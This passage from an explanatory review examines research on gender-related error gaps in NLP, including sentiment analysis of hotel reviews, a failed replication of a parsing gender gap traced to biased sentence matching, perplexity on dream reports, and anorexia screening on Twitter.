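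Sikdar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are "not very good" at the task. Counting the 55 reviews without a majority as failures lowers the success rate to 68%. But the three volunteers on each of those reviews had presumably picked three different answers out of the four, so two of them must have named the same gender. The published counts don't show how often that gender was right.

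However, the sample may have been unusually easy. The team's classifier had identified these authors' gender correctly and with high confidence, although it was right for only 75% of reviews overall.

People guess an author's gender more accurately when they see more text. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, showed participants 20 tweets by one person at a time. Single guesses at the person's gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of nine guesses was right 85.8% of the time. Participants relied on stereotypes, such as that men post more about sport and business and women show more joy. These stereotypes were mostly accurate, but participants sometimes applied them too strongly. In both studies, people mistook men for women more often than women for men.

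Flekova and colleagues then trained two classifiers to predict gender from the tweets of the same 2,607 people, one using each person's actual gender and the other using the participants' majority guess. On new users, the classifier trained on actual gender recognised 86% of the men, and the one trained on guesses recognised 79%. The participants had recognised 83.5% of the men, so the second classifier seems to have enlarged their mistake. A classifier trained on readers' emotion labels could do the same.

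Readers can also associate a text with one gender without trying to guess who wrote it. For *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025) had 130 people rate the style of 510 texts on a five-point scale from very feminine to very masculine, with ten ratings for each text. Agreement was low (0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and "neutral" was the most common answer. Even so, raters tended to judge texts with intensely joyful words as more feminine and texts with words that convey dominance as more masculine.

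These ratings describe a text's style and are a poor guide to its author's gender. For example, the raters perceived texts with more adverbs as more masculine, whereas earlier research had linked adverbs to female authors. The instructions also included examples of feminine and masculine style, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these may have encouraged stereotyped answers.

The connection between joy and femininity matters most for emotion labelling. Words that tell a reader what the author felt can also suggest the author's gender, which may affect how the reader interprets the rest of the text. Someone who reads "my wife" in the description about the rude daughter will probably picture a male author, and may therefore choose anger over shame. Neither the enISEAR reanalysis nor the studies of perceived gender tested this. Researchers could show some readers the original sentence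 and others a version with "husband", then compare the emotions they choose.

### The reader's own gender

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) examined whether men and women label texts differently, which is a separate question from whether readers misjudge male or female authors. They used four datasets: emotions in news headlines, the sentiment of short texts, the similarity of words, and whether a writer is committed to the truth of a statement. Because each person gave many labels, they repeatedly shuffled the annotators between the two gender groups, keeping each person's labels together, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones.

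The researchers found only one significant difference between men's and women's answers. In the sentiment data, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did (P = 0.0209). This P value is probably too low, because the researchers decided which answers to compare after seeing how the two groups differed. Neither men nor women agreed more with their own gender than with the other.

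The result for emotions is much less informative than the one for sentiment, because only three men and three women labelled the headlines. There are ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even the largest possible difference would arise by chance one time in ten.

*Like trainer, like bot?*, by Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), found that women rated Wikipedia comments slightly less toxic than men did, by 0.043 points on a five-step scale, and agreed with one another a little less. Binns and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on men's and women's labels. The classifier trained on men's labels missed 54% of the comments that men considered toxic and 58% of those that women considered toxic. The classifier trained on women's labels missed 53% and 57%. Switching the training labels from men's to women's therefore changed the miss rate by only one point, while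 switching the test labels changed it by four.

Results on other subjective tasks are mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that annotators' gender did not significantly affect whether they called a tweet sexist, and that the tweet's content mattered more than who read it. *P1SCO* (2026), which asked people to label social qualities such as trust, status and conflict in online comments, found modest differences between men's and women's labels that varied by platform.

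None of these comparisons shows whether readers are more accurate with authors of their own gender. In an invented example, women misread 20% of women's texts and 30% of men's, while men misread 30% of women's texts and 20% of men's. If women and men wrote equal numbers of texts, male and female readers would each misread 25% overall, so comparing their overall accuracy would not reveal this pattern. But if 70% of the readers are women, the panel misreads 27% of men's texts and 23% of women's, a gap about as large as the one in enISEAR.

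Nobody appears to have published enISEAR error rates for each combination of author's and reader's gender. Women wrote 58% of the descriptions. If women also made up 58% of the readers, the error rates in the invented example would produce a gap of only 1.6 points. A mismatch between readers and authors would therefore have to be much stronger to explain the whole difference.

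## Hotel and restaurant reviews: the same rating in plainer words

People who review a hotel or restaurant on TripAdvisor also rate it on a five-point scale. Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Wolverhampton, used these ratings to test whether software that detects opinions is equally accurate on men's and women's reviews. *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018) tested a lexicon program, and *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (2018) extended the test to classifiers that learn from examples. Both kinds of software were slightly more accurate on women's reviews. Smirnov and colleagues later cited this result as a reason why detectors might make more errors on men's TalkLife posts.

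### Comparing men and women who gave the same rating

All the reviewers lived in the United Kingdom. For the machine-learning study, Thelwall downloaded a random tenth of TripAdvisor's pages about places in England in early 2017 and found about 3.6 million reviews by people who gave a UK location. Thelwall used the reviewers' ratings as the correct answers, so no annotator had to judge what a reviewer meant.

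TripAdvisor's pages did not give the reviewers' gender, so Thelwall inferred it from the first name or the first part of the user name. A name counted only if it had at least four letters and at least 90% of the people with that name in the 1990 US census were one gender. This excluded about 70% of the reviews. The classifiers received only the review text.

Thelwall then built sets of reviews with equal numbers at each of the five ratings and at most one review per person. Like the comparisons within single mood tags on TalkLife, this prevents a gap from arising merely because one gender gives more of the hard-to-predict ratings.

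Limiting each person to one review also prevents a few prolific users from influencing the result, as they could in the TalkLife data. But matching raised the share of reviews with the lowest rating from about 6% to 20%, so the gap in a company's ordinary mix of reviews could be larger or smaller than the one in these studies.

### How SentiStrength scores a sentence

The lexicon program was SentiStrength, which gives each sentence a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from −1 to −5. A score of 1 or −1 means it found no sentiment of that kind. The strongest positive and negative words set the two scores, and words such as "really" can strengthen the word that follows. The total is the sum of the two scores, so it can run from −4 to 4. For example, "Really wonderful food but boring show" gets +4 for the food and −2 for the show, a total of +2.

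SentiStrength was significantly less accurate on men's reviews than on women's, both for restaurants and for every type of hotel that Thelwall tested, although the bias was slight. In the University of Wolverhampton press release *Sentiment analysis software has female gender bias, research reveals* (2018), Thelwall says companies that rely on such software get a "slightly female-tinged view of the world".

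According to the University of Wolverhampton, women also used more words like "lovely", "delicious" and "amazing", while men used more factual words, such as "location", "building" and "beer". A lexicon scores "lovely" but not "building".

In an invented example, one guest writes "A lovely hotel" and another writes "We have already booked for next year". Both guests give the top rating, and most readers would recognise both comments as praise. SentiStrength would give the first a positive total but the second a total of zero, because it contains no sentiment word.

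A difference in vocabulary doesn't necessarily cause many errors, because the program uses only the strongest word in a review. If a man leaves out "lovely" but calls the breakfast "fantastic", his review scores no lower, and most people who give a hotel the top rating probably use at least one such word. The program makes errors mainly when a review has none.

Thelwall concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. The difference in vocabulary fits this explanation well but does not prove it, since men's reviews could also differ in length, irony or how many complaints they mix with praise. A more direct test would compare men's and women's reviews with the same rating and the same number of scored words. If explicitness is the cause, most of the error gap should disappear.

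Thelwall also tried adjusting the lexicon separately for each gender and found no evidence that this solved the problem. That makes sense if the problem is that some reviews lack sentiment words, because changing the score of "lovely" doesn't affect a review that doesn't contain it. The later paper similarly suggests that men and women may differ mainly in their use of words outside the lexicon, which express no explicit sentiment.

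### Training on men's reviews, women's reviews or both

A classifier that learns from examples can use more than a list of sentiment words. The machine-learning study used a support vector machine, which weights words and phrases to separate the ratings. It could use any sequence of one to three words, punctuation marks or emoticons, so if satisfied men often wrote "will be back", it could learn that this phrase goes with a high rating.

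Thelwall trained classifiers on men's reviews only, on women's reviews only, or on equal numbers of both, and tested each of them on men's reviews and on women's reviews. The tests never included a review that the classifier had already seen. The study ran this crossed design on 3-star hotels, 4-star hotels, all hotels and restaurants, with training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 reviews, and with 8,000 where there were enough. (The stars here are the hotel's official grade, not the reviewer's rating.)

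The study measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. For 3-star hotels, with 4,000 training reviews, the correlations were between 0.775 and 0.78 for women's reviews and between 0.745 and 0.76 for men's. Even the classifier trained only on men's reviews predicted women's ratings better than men's.

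This is strong evidence against scarcity as the main cause. If a shortage of men's reviews caused the problem, training only on men's reviews should remove it and put women at a disadvantage. Instead, changing the training set moved the correlation by no more than 0.005 for women's reviews and 0.015 for men's. The lowest correlation for women was still 0.015 above the highest for men.

The other datasets gave the same result. In 13 of the 14 combinations of dataset and training size, all three correlations for women's reviews were higher than all three for men's. In the remaining one (all hotels, 8,000 reviews), the classifier trained on men's reviews did slightly worse on women's reviews than the mixed classifier did on men's.

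The design also makes two other explanations unlikely. A classifier trained only on men's reviews cannot have learned to predict ratings from signs of gender, because every author in its training data was a man. If men simply gave some words different meanings, a classifier trained on their reviews should have learned those meanings and done at least as well on men's reviews as on women's.

Training on reviews by the same gender helped a little. For women's reviews, the classifier trained on women's reviews was the best of the three in 10 of the 14 combinations. For men's reviews, the classifier trained on men's reviews was best in only 7, but the one trained on women's reviews was worst in 13. A developer who trained only on women's reviews would therefore widen the existing gap somewhat.

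Adding more training data helped more than using only reviews by the gender being tested. In every case, a classifier trained on 1,000 reviews by men and 1,000 by women beat one trained on 1,000 reviews by the gender it was tested on. A developer with 1,000 reviews by men can therefore improve predictions for men by adding 1,000 by women. Thelwall recommends separate classifiers for men and women only for developers who have more training data than their system can handle.

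The mixed classifier's correlations for 3-star hotels were about 0.78 and 0.76. If each test used about 4,000 reviews, chance alone would typically change the difference between them by about 0.009, and the observed difference is a little over twice that. On its own, this result would be only modest evidence of a real gap. The repetition across hotels and restaurants makes it more convincing, although the 14 combinations overlap because the set of all hotels includes the 3-star and 4-star ones.

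Correlation also misses some kinds of error. If a classifier rated every man's review one point too low, the correlation would still be perfect. The figures show that predictions follow men's ratings less closely than women's, but not whether the classifier misclassifies men's praise as indifference, as the lexicon would.

### Words that change from positive to negative

The small benefit of same-gender training suggests that some words are better clues to one gender's opinions than to the other's. Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, looked for the most extreme cases, words that tend to be positive when women use them and negative when men do, or the reverse. One example is "weakness", which is positive when a woman tweets that chocolate is her weakness and negative when a man tweets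 that the other side knows "our weakness".

For each language (English, Spanish and Russian), the team took 400,000 tweets by men and 400,000 by women and counted how often each word appeared together with words already known to be positive or negative. If a word appears $P_g$ times with positive words and $N_g$ times with negative words in the tweets of gender $g$, its positive share for that gender is

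$$p(+\mid g)=\frac{P_g}{P_g+N_g}.$$

The team then looked for words that men and women used about equally often but that had a large difference between the two shares. The share was 0.7 higher among women for "perfecting" and 0.7 higher among men for "dogfighting", perhaps because some of the men were writing about fighter planes.

Individual words on this list deserve some caution because Volkova and colleagues do not give counts for single words. If a word were equally positive for both genders but appeared only five times in each group's tweets, the two shares would still differ by 0.6 or more about one time in ten. The English lexicon had 21,500 terms, and if thousands of them were that rare, many would look strongly gendered by chance.

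The team checked that the list was useful as a whole. They built classifiers that counted words typical of men's sentiment separately from words typical of women's, then rebuilt them after randomly shuffling which words belonged to which gender. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 1.4% to 4.4%, so the real lists contained some information.

The gain from that information was small. For telling positive from negative English tweets, the gender-specific lists raised one classifier's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.82 and another's from 0.82 to 0.83. A simpler English classifier that used only word counts, with no sentiment lists, had an F1 of about 0.82, calculated from its published precision and recall. The case for gender-specific lists is stronger in Spanish, where the same comparison gives 0.68 with them and 0.65 with word counts alone.

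Adding the author's gender as a feature did not significantly improve the classifier. The classifier in this test was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of the text, so the gender feature adds the same amount to every tweet by a woman. This can make all women's tweets look slightly more positive, but it can't make "weakness" count as positive in a woman's tweet and negative in a man's. For that, the classifier needs a separate weight for the word in each group.

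The team kept words whose sentiment differs by gender and counted the men's and women's lists separately. In one version, the classifier used only the list for the author's own gender, so that version would not work under gender-blind conditions. Thelwall recommends the method as the best way to use gender information but describes it, not quite accurately, as ignoring the words whose sentiment differs.

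Volkova and colleagues report accuracy for all tweets together, so their results don't show whether men's or women's tweets had more errors. Their labels also came from five paid annotators per tweet, not from the people who wrote the tweets. The study does give evidence that some words mean different things when men and women use them, and that accounting for this improves accuracy modestly. Such differences could explain why same-gender training helps with the hotel reviews, but not why a classifier trained on men's reviews still did better on women's.

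### Do men and women use the ratings in the same way?

Both of Thelwall's studies depend on a rating meaning the same thing whoever gives it. Bayerl, Dover and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Gender rating gap in online reviews*. They analysed 1.2 billion observations from five review platforms and found that women's average ratings were higher than men's. The gap was around 0.1 stars, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Women are less prone to share their dissatisfaction online than men*. They suggest that men and women generally don't differ in their real attitudes.

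The researchers explain in *Behind-the-Paper*, a blog post about the work, that dissatisfied women are less likely than dissatisfied men to post a review, while satisfied women and men are about equally likely to post one. Thelwall's matching removes the most obvious effect, since each set has equal numbers of one-point reviews by women and men. But it doesn't ensure that the reviewers were equally angry. If mildly disappointed women stay silent, the women who post low ratings may have stronger complaints, which are easier for software to recognise.

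This kind of selection should matter mostly for low ratings. Bayerl and colleagues found little difference in who posts at the top end, so selection could not easily explain any error gap among top-rated reviews. Separate error figures for each rating would help show how much of the overall gap comes from unhappy customers.

Men might also choose their ratings less consistently than women. Every classifier would then predict men's ratings less well, whatever its training data, which is the pattern in the crossed experiments. Random noise making up only about 5% of the variation in men's ratings would lower a correlation from 0.78 to 0.76. On a balanced five-point scale, there would be roughly that much noise if one man in ten gave a rating one point away from the one that fitted his opinion, and women always gave the right one.

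The crossed design cannot show whether men's ratings are less consistent or their writing is less explicit. Asking people to guess the ratings from the reviews would not settle this either, because they would do worse on men's reviews in both cases. Researchers could ask reviewers to rate the same stay again some weeks later. If men's two ratings agreed as closely as women's, inconsistency would be a poor explanation. Until someone does this, the best reason to prefer Thelwall's account is the difference in vocabulary, because it is found in the texts themselves.

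The name-based method also adds uncertainty. Thelwall designed it to be at least 90% accurate, and random mistakes at that rate would make the measured gap up to about a fifth smaller than the true one. The reviewers it left out are a bigger concern. Young people may be more likely to use pseudonyms, and the method excludes many Sikhs, whose first names are often gender-neutral. Men who review under their real names may also write more cautiously than men who don't, in which case the gap would be weaker evidence about men in general.

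### Would a newer model understand plain praise?

Thelwall's classifiers were simple even by 2018 standards. The support vector machine used at most 1,000 words and phrases in each test, chosen for their correlation with the ratings. This method detects explicit praise well because many reviewers use the same few words. But people can imply satisfaction in many other ways ("we stayed an extra night"), and each phrase may be too rare to be chosen. A large language model can understand such a sentence without having seen it in a labelled review, so it might make fewer of the errors that are more common in men's reviews.

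No one appears to have tested this by comparing a recent language model's errors on reviews by men and women. *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness* (Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It had GPT-4 guess the star ratings of 28,900 product reviews, and the guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.763. GPT-4 got 37% of the reviews wrong, but only about 5% by two stars or more. The correlation is not directly comparable with Thelwall's, because the products were different and the ratings were not balanced.

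GPT-4 made slightly smaller errors on products that people buy for pleasure, such as mascara, than on practical ones, such as printers. The difference was 0.058 stars after the researchers accounted for the rating and the length and age of the review. They had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that AI systems perform worse in emotional contexts. They suggest that reviewers of products bought for pleasure use more openly evaluative words, such as "great!".

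If that is right, explicit wording still helps a much more capable model, and a group that writes less explicitly would still be at a disadvantage. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Winter and colleagues report that reviews of products bought for pleasure were more subjective, yet their coefficient is negative, which fits only if they reversed the coding of the two product types for that test. Printers and mascara also differ in many other ways, and they did not record the reviewers' gender.

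### Thelwall's correction factor

Even a small gap can favour one product over another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women review each of two hotels. The first satisfies 600 men and 400 women, and the second satisfies 400 men and 600 women, so each has 1,000 satisfied guests. A program that detects 80% of women's positive reviews and 76% of men's finds 776 at the first hotel and 784 at the second, so the hotel that women prefer looks about 1% more popular.

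Thelwall proposes to measure the program's accuracy separately for each gender and multiply the men's results by a factor that makes up for the sentiment it missed. If the program detects a share $s_F$ of women's positive reviews and $s_M$ of men's, the factor is

$$\frac{s_F}{s_M}=\frac{0.80}{0.76}\approx 1.053.$$

At the first hotel, the program found 456 positive reviews by men, and the factor raises this to 480. At the second, the factor raises the count from 304 to 320. Both hotels now have a total of 800 positive reviews, which is still too low but no longer favours either hotel.

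The calculation works here because the program never marks an unsatisfied guest's review as positive. Suppose it did so for 10% of unsatisfied guests of each gender, and only 10% of all guests were satisfied. It would then count 17.0% of women's reviews and 16.6% of men's as positive. Multiplying the men's figure by 1.053 gives 17.5%, which makes men seem more satisfied than women, because the factor enlarges the false alarms along with the correct detections.

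A better correction uses the false positive rate as well. If $p$ is the share of reviews that the program marks as positive, $s$ the share of positive reviews it detects and $u$ the share of other reviews it wrongly marks, the true share of positive reviews is

$$\frac{p-u}{s-u}.$$

For the men in this example, that is $(0.166-0.10)/(0.76-0.10)$, or 10%, which is correct. The same formula gives 10% for the women.

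Either method needs a sample of reviews with reliable ratings from both genders, and the sample must resemble the texts the company wants to analyse. Thelwall found that the order of the correlations varied between types of hotel and concluded that the role of gender depends on what people are reviewing. A factor calculated from hotel reviews may therefore be wrong for phone reviews, and even more so for political tweets, which have no ratings.

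The company also needs to know the gender of everyone whose texts it counts. With Thelwall's name-based method, it could apply the correction to only about 30% of reviews, and it would have to assume that the rest had the same mix of men and women. The correction also works only on totals. The company can use it to estimate how many satisfied men the program missed, but not to find their reviews, so it doesn't help a hotel that uses the program to decide which guests to answer.

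## Parsing newspaper sentences: a reported gender gap that did not replicate

People disagree less about the grammar of a newspaper sentence than about whether a post is sad or a review is positive, so grammar software allows a test of gender-blind bias in which the correct answers are fairly certain. Thelwall's crossed training on hotel reviews gave little support to the idea that the composition of training data causes error gaps. But a similar, widely cited experiment on Wall Street Journal articles, published a year later, seemed to show that grammar software handled men's sentences well only because men had written most of its training data.

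### How a parser works and how researchers score it

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective or other part of speech. It has to use context, because "book" is a verb in "book a flight" and a noun in "read a book". A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. In "Book me the flight through Houston", the head of "flight" is "book", and "flight" is its direct object. "Book" depends on no other word, so the parser marks it as the root of the sentence.

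The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which the parser finds both the right head and the right relation. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a parser gets four of the six words in the Houston sentence right, a score of 67%. For one of the other two words, "flight", it finds the right head, "book", but the wrong relation. The unlabelled attachment score requires only the right head, so it counts "flight" as correct and comes to 83%.

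Developers train and test parsers on treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose grammar people have analysed or corrected by hand.

### The Wall Street Journal experiment

Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019), in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, used articles from 1989 in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection for English. The treebank does not record the writers' gender, so the team looked up the bylines in a newspaper database and inferred gender from first names. This gave them 886 articles by 96 women and 283 men, and the parser received only the text.

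Women had written 7,282 of the sentences and men 19,400. To compare equal amounts, the team picked 7,282 of the men's sentences, trying to match the women's in length. They then trained SyntaxNet, a leading parser at the time, on women's sentences, men's sentences or an equal mixture, with the same number of sentences each time. Each test set had 728 sentences, and the team averaged the results of 25 runs. These are the labelled attachment scores:

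| Tested on | Trained on women's sentences | Trained on men's sentences | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sentences | 83.17 | 83.12 | 83.46 |
| Men's sentences | 81.15 | 83.21 | 82.53 |
| A mixture | 82.01 | 83.11 | 83.03 |

The scores for women's sentences hardly depend on the training data. The scores for men's sentences fall by two points when the parser is trained only on women's sentences, and they fall somewhat even with the mixture. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's syntax is "resilient", because a parser trained on anyone's sentences can handle it, and that men had "lucked out" by being the majority in the data. On this view, a treebank with more sentences by women could have made parsers significantly worse for male writers.

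Some of the differences behind this account are very small. The mixture beat women-only training on women's sentences by 0.29 points, or about 50 words in a test set of roughly 17,500. The team did not report a significance test.

### The replication

Go and Falenska reran the parsing experiments five years later. SyntaxNet no longer ran on current software, so they rebuilt its main design, a transition-based parser, which reads a sentence from left to right and decides at each step whether to link two words or wait. They also built a graph-based parser, which scores the possible links between words and then looks for the best complete tree. They tested the first parser in English and both in German, on 3,550 newspaper sentences written by women and 15,184 written by men. They trained every model six times with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training)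 and tested the differences for significance.

Their average labelled attachment scores were:

| Parser and test sentences | Trained on women's sentences | Trained on men's sentences | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, transition-based: women's | 85.24 | 84.58 | 85.11 |
| English, transition-based: men's | 83.03 | 83.70 | 83.73 |
| German, transition-based: women's | 76.67 | 76.66 | 77.10 |
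| German, transition-based: men's | 73.02 | 73.89 | 74.01 |
| German, graph-based: women's | 75.72 | 75.04 | 75.30 |
| German, graph-based: men's | 72.36 | 73.37 | 73.31 |

The original pattern did not replicate. In English, parsers trained on the same gender scored 0.66 points higher on women's sentences and 0.67 points higher on men's than parsers trained on the other gender. In the original experiment, these gains were 0.05 and 2.06. Adding women's sentences to the training data also no longer lowered scores on men's English sentences compared with training on men's sentences alone.

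The German transition-based parser's results came closest to those of the first study, with women's sentences parsed most accurately after mixed training. But none of the differences that the "resilience" account depends on was significant in those results, and the graph-based parser gave a different ranking on the same German sentences.

Instead, all nine models parsed women's sentences more accurately than men's, by 0.9 to 3.7 points. Taken at face value, this would be an error gap that disadvantages men even when men wrote all the training data, similar to the one Thelwall found in reviews.

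### How matching made the men's sentences longer

Go and Falenska had deliberately copied the first team's method of selecting men's sentences, and they traced the new pattern to it. In the full English data, men's sentences were on average 0.24 tokens (words or punctuation marks) shorter than women's. After matching, they were 3.19 tokens longer. In German, men's sentences went from 0.13 tokens shorter to 2.41 longer.

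The procedure sorts the women's and men's sentences separately from longest to shortest. It then pairs each woman's sentence, in that order, with a man's sentence that has between 75% and 125% as many tokens. If it picks the first man's sentence that qualifies, that will be the longest one allowed.

Suppose three sentences by women have 40, 30 and 20 tokens, and nine by men have 48, 40, 36, 30, 29, 24, 20, 19 and 15. The men's average is 29, slightly below the women's 30. The program pairs 40 with 48, 30 with 36, and 20 with 24, although an exact match was available each time. The selected men's sentences average 36 tokens. This can happen because there are many more men's sentences, so the program keeps finding long ones.

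Go and Falenska give the permitted difference as 15% instead of 25%. If the program always took the longest sentence allowed, the men's sentences would be nearly 15% longer than the women's. The actual difference was about 13%.

The problem is visible in the first paper's figures. Garimella and colleagues list 175,107 tokens in the women's 7,282 sentences and 202,144 in the men's, or 24.0 tokens per sentence for women and 27.8 for men. In the full data, the averages are 24.0 and 23.8. The team aimed to keep the two totals within about 15% of each other and did, but 15% is a large difference for a parser.

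Longer sentences are usually harder to parse because each word has more possible heads, and the right one may be further away. A transition-based parser can also make an early mistake that leads to others. But how much length reduces accuracy depends on the parser. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) found the usual decline in parsers with simpler word representations. When they added representations from BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, accuracy rose with length up to about 30 words. Go and Falenska used the simpler kind of parser so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

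Length may not explain the whole gap. Women's and men's sentences differed less in length in German than in English, yet the average gap between their scores was larger, at 2.8 points compared with 1.5. German grammar may make long sentences harder to parse, and chance could account for much of this result because the German test sets had only about 355 sentences for each gender. Go and Falenska did not repeat the experiment with properly matched sentences, which would be the most direct test of whether any gap remains.

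### What is left of the original finding

Parsers may do better on sentences by writers of the gender they were trained on. In all six comparisons, the labelled score was higher with same-gender training than with other-gender training, although one difference was only 0.01 points. Only one of the six differences in labelled score was significant, compared with four of the six in unlabelled score.

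The lack of significance is weaker evidence than it may seem. Go and Falenska used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs. With six pairs, the usual two-sided version can give a P value below 0.05 only if the same model does better in all six, so a real but modest advantage could easily fail to reach significance.

Sentence length may also have contributed to this advantage. The women's training sentences were shorter and contained fewer words in total, which would put a parser trained on them at a disadvantage on the men's longer sentences. Length less easily explains why training on women's sentences also helped with women's English sentences, because the men's training data contained more words. The advantage could also come from having the same journalists in the training and test data. Garimella and colleagues made sure that no journalist appeared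 in both, while Go and Falenska describe a simpler split and do not mention this precaution. If some journalists did appear in both, same-gender training would have included more of those journalists' own writing.

The replication covered only parsing, so it did not retest the first team's results for part-of-speech tagging. On men's sentences, taggers scored 96.08% when trained on men's sentences and 95.03% when trained on women's. On women's sentences, they scored 95.90% when trained on women's sentences and 95.47% when trained on men's. However, the tagging experiments used the same unevenly matched sentences as the parsing experiments.

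Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a stronger system. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to parse English web text and reached a labelled score of 94.1. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026), Afridi, Ali and Passarotti gave two open-weight models three worked examples per sentence, without further training, and the models scored only 72.4 and 73.2. Neither team compared scores by the writer's gender. Go and Falenska knew of only two treebanks that would allow this comparison, and they had used both.

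### Checks for a claimed error gap

Length is the easiest factor to check, because a researcher can compare men's and women's texts within narrow length bands, where a difference in average length has little effect. *CAIT* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between children's speech and adults' speech to children. Children's utterances tend to be shorter, which should make them easier to parse, but both parsers tested did better on the adults' speech in every length band, so sentence length cannot explain the gap. *The Fragility of Multi-Treebank Parsing Evaluation* (2022) describes a case where length did matter. One researcher had linked the difficulty of a treebank to how many of its test sentences had the same tree shape as a training sentence, but a later study found that treebank size and average sentence length explained much of the link.

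Topic is harder to rule out as a cause. Garimella and colleagues sorted the articles into ten topics by computer and found a correlation of 0.85 between the men's and women's topics. They took this to mean that the differences in accuracy came from syntax. But ten broad topics can't capture which companies and people a journalist writes about, and the largest differences in their tagging results involve such names. On men's sentences, the tagger recognised 95.3% of proper nouns after training on men's sentences and 90.1% after training on women's. On women's sentences, it recognised 95.0% after training on women's and 91.6% after training on men's. If one word in ten is a proper noun, names account for about half of the same-gender advantage in tagging for men and most of it for women. The advantage would then be largely a difference in vocabulary. A researcher could test this by replacing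 all names with made-up ones.

Training with six random seeds shows whether the same data would produce the same ranking again, but not whether another set of sentences would. To estimate that, researchers can draw many random samples from the test sentences and recalculate the difference each time. When Afridi and colleagues did this with 2,077 sentences, one prompting method's lead of 1.87 points over another had a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.69. By comparison, a lead of 0.29 points on 728 sentences deserves a good deal of caution. For a gender gap, resampling whole authors would be better still, since a few journalists with unusual styles could otherwise create what looks like a difference between men and women.

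A second dataset protects against quirks of the first only if the researchers don't carry the same flaw into it. The German data helped show that the original ranking was unstable. But the German data also reproduced the apparent advantage for women's sentences, because Go and Falenska had matched the sentences by the same method. If they had considered only the scores, the agreement between two languages and two kinds of parser would have seemed like strong confirmation of that advantage.

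### Men's dream reports are easier to predict

Bertolini, Consoli and Weeds (2025), in *Dreams are more "predictable" than you think*, measured how well language models could predict each report in DreamBank, an online collection of dream reports, word by word and without being given the dreamer's gender. They found a gender difference in the opposite direction from the one expected from report length.

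The measure is called perplexity. If a report has $t$ words and the model gives the $i$-th word probability $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ after reading the words before it, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower values mean the text was more predictable to the model.

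Men's reports had significantly lower perplexity than women's for both models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They were also significantly shorter. Longer reports generally had lower perplexity because they give the model more context, so the difference in length should have made men's reports less predictable. Length therefore can't explain this result, though it helps explain the parsing scores.

Bertolini and colleagues suggest that the models may predict men's reports better because men wrote most of the internet text in their training data. This explanation is less convincing because they also found that reports by blind people were more predictable than those by sighted people, although blind people did not write most of the internet. A group's reports can be predictable for other reasons, such as a narrower range of content. Researchers could look for the source of the difference in OLMo's training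 data, which are public, or train small models on different mixtures of men's and women's text.

The comparison would also need some of the checks above. DreamBank contains long series of dreams from one person, and a few prolific dreamers could strongly influence the average for their gender. More recent reports were slightly more predictable, which would matter if men's and women's reports came from different decades.

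A text with low perplexity is typical of what a model has learned, but the model may still misinterpret it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote personal narratives, and their average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, fell from 22.8 to 17.7. The rewritten versions were closer to standard prose, but a classifier would not necessarily identify the writer's feelings more accurately from them. "I went to work and came home" is easy to predict and contains almost no information about mood. Men's writing could therefore be more predictable than women's and still lead to more errors in emotion detection.

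## Screening social media for anorexia and depression: who is in the data

A mental-health screening tool usually makes one decision per person, whereas a parser makes hundreds about a single newspaper article. A screening study can therefore contain over a million tweets but only a few dozen men with the disorder it screens for.

In *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to find Spanish-speaking Twitter users with signs of anorexia. They report that the classifiers missed 8.2% of the women with such signs and 0.5% of the men. Women made up 72% of the users with signs of anorexia, so a simple shortage of women's data can't explain why the classifiers would miss them more often. But other figures in the study raise doubts about whether these rates count missed cases.

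### The Twitter users and their labels

The data came from Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media*. They searched for phrases common in eating-disorder communities, and three psychologists and two psychiatrists read samples of each user's tweets. At least three of the five had to agree on a label. The researchers removed names and other personal details and translated the text into English before the annotators saw it. The translation probably hid gender further, because many Spanish adjectives show the speaker's gender ("cansado" or "cansada" for "tired") and English ones don't. Because the annotators saw only the tweets, the labels record apparent signs of anorexia, not diagnoses.

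There were two kinds of control users. "Focused" controls used words related to anorexia but showed no signs of it, and the others were a random sample of Twitter users. After leaving out organisations and users with missing data, Solans Noguero and colleagues had 503 people:

| | Signs of anorexia | Controls | Share with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 127 | 157 | 45% |
| Men | 50 | 169 | 23% |

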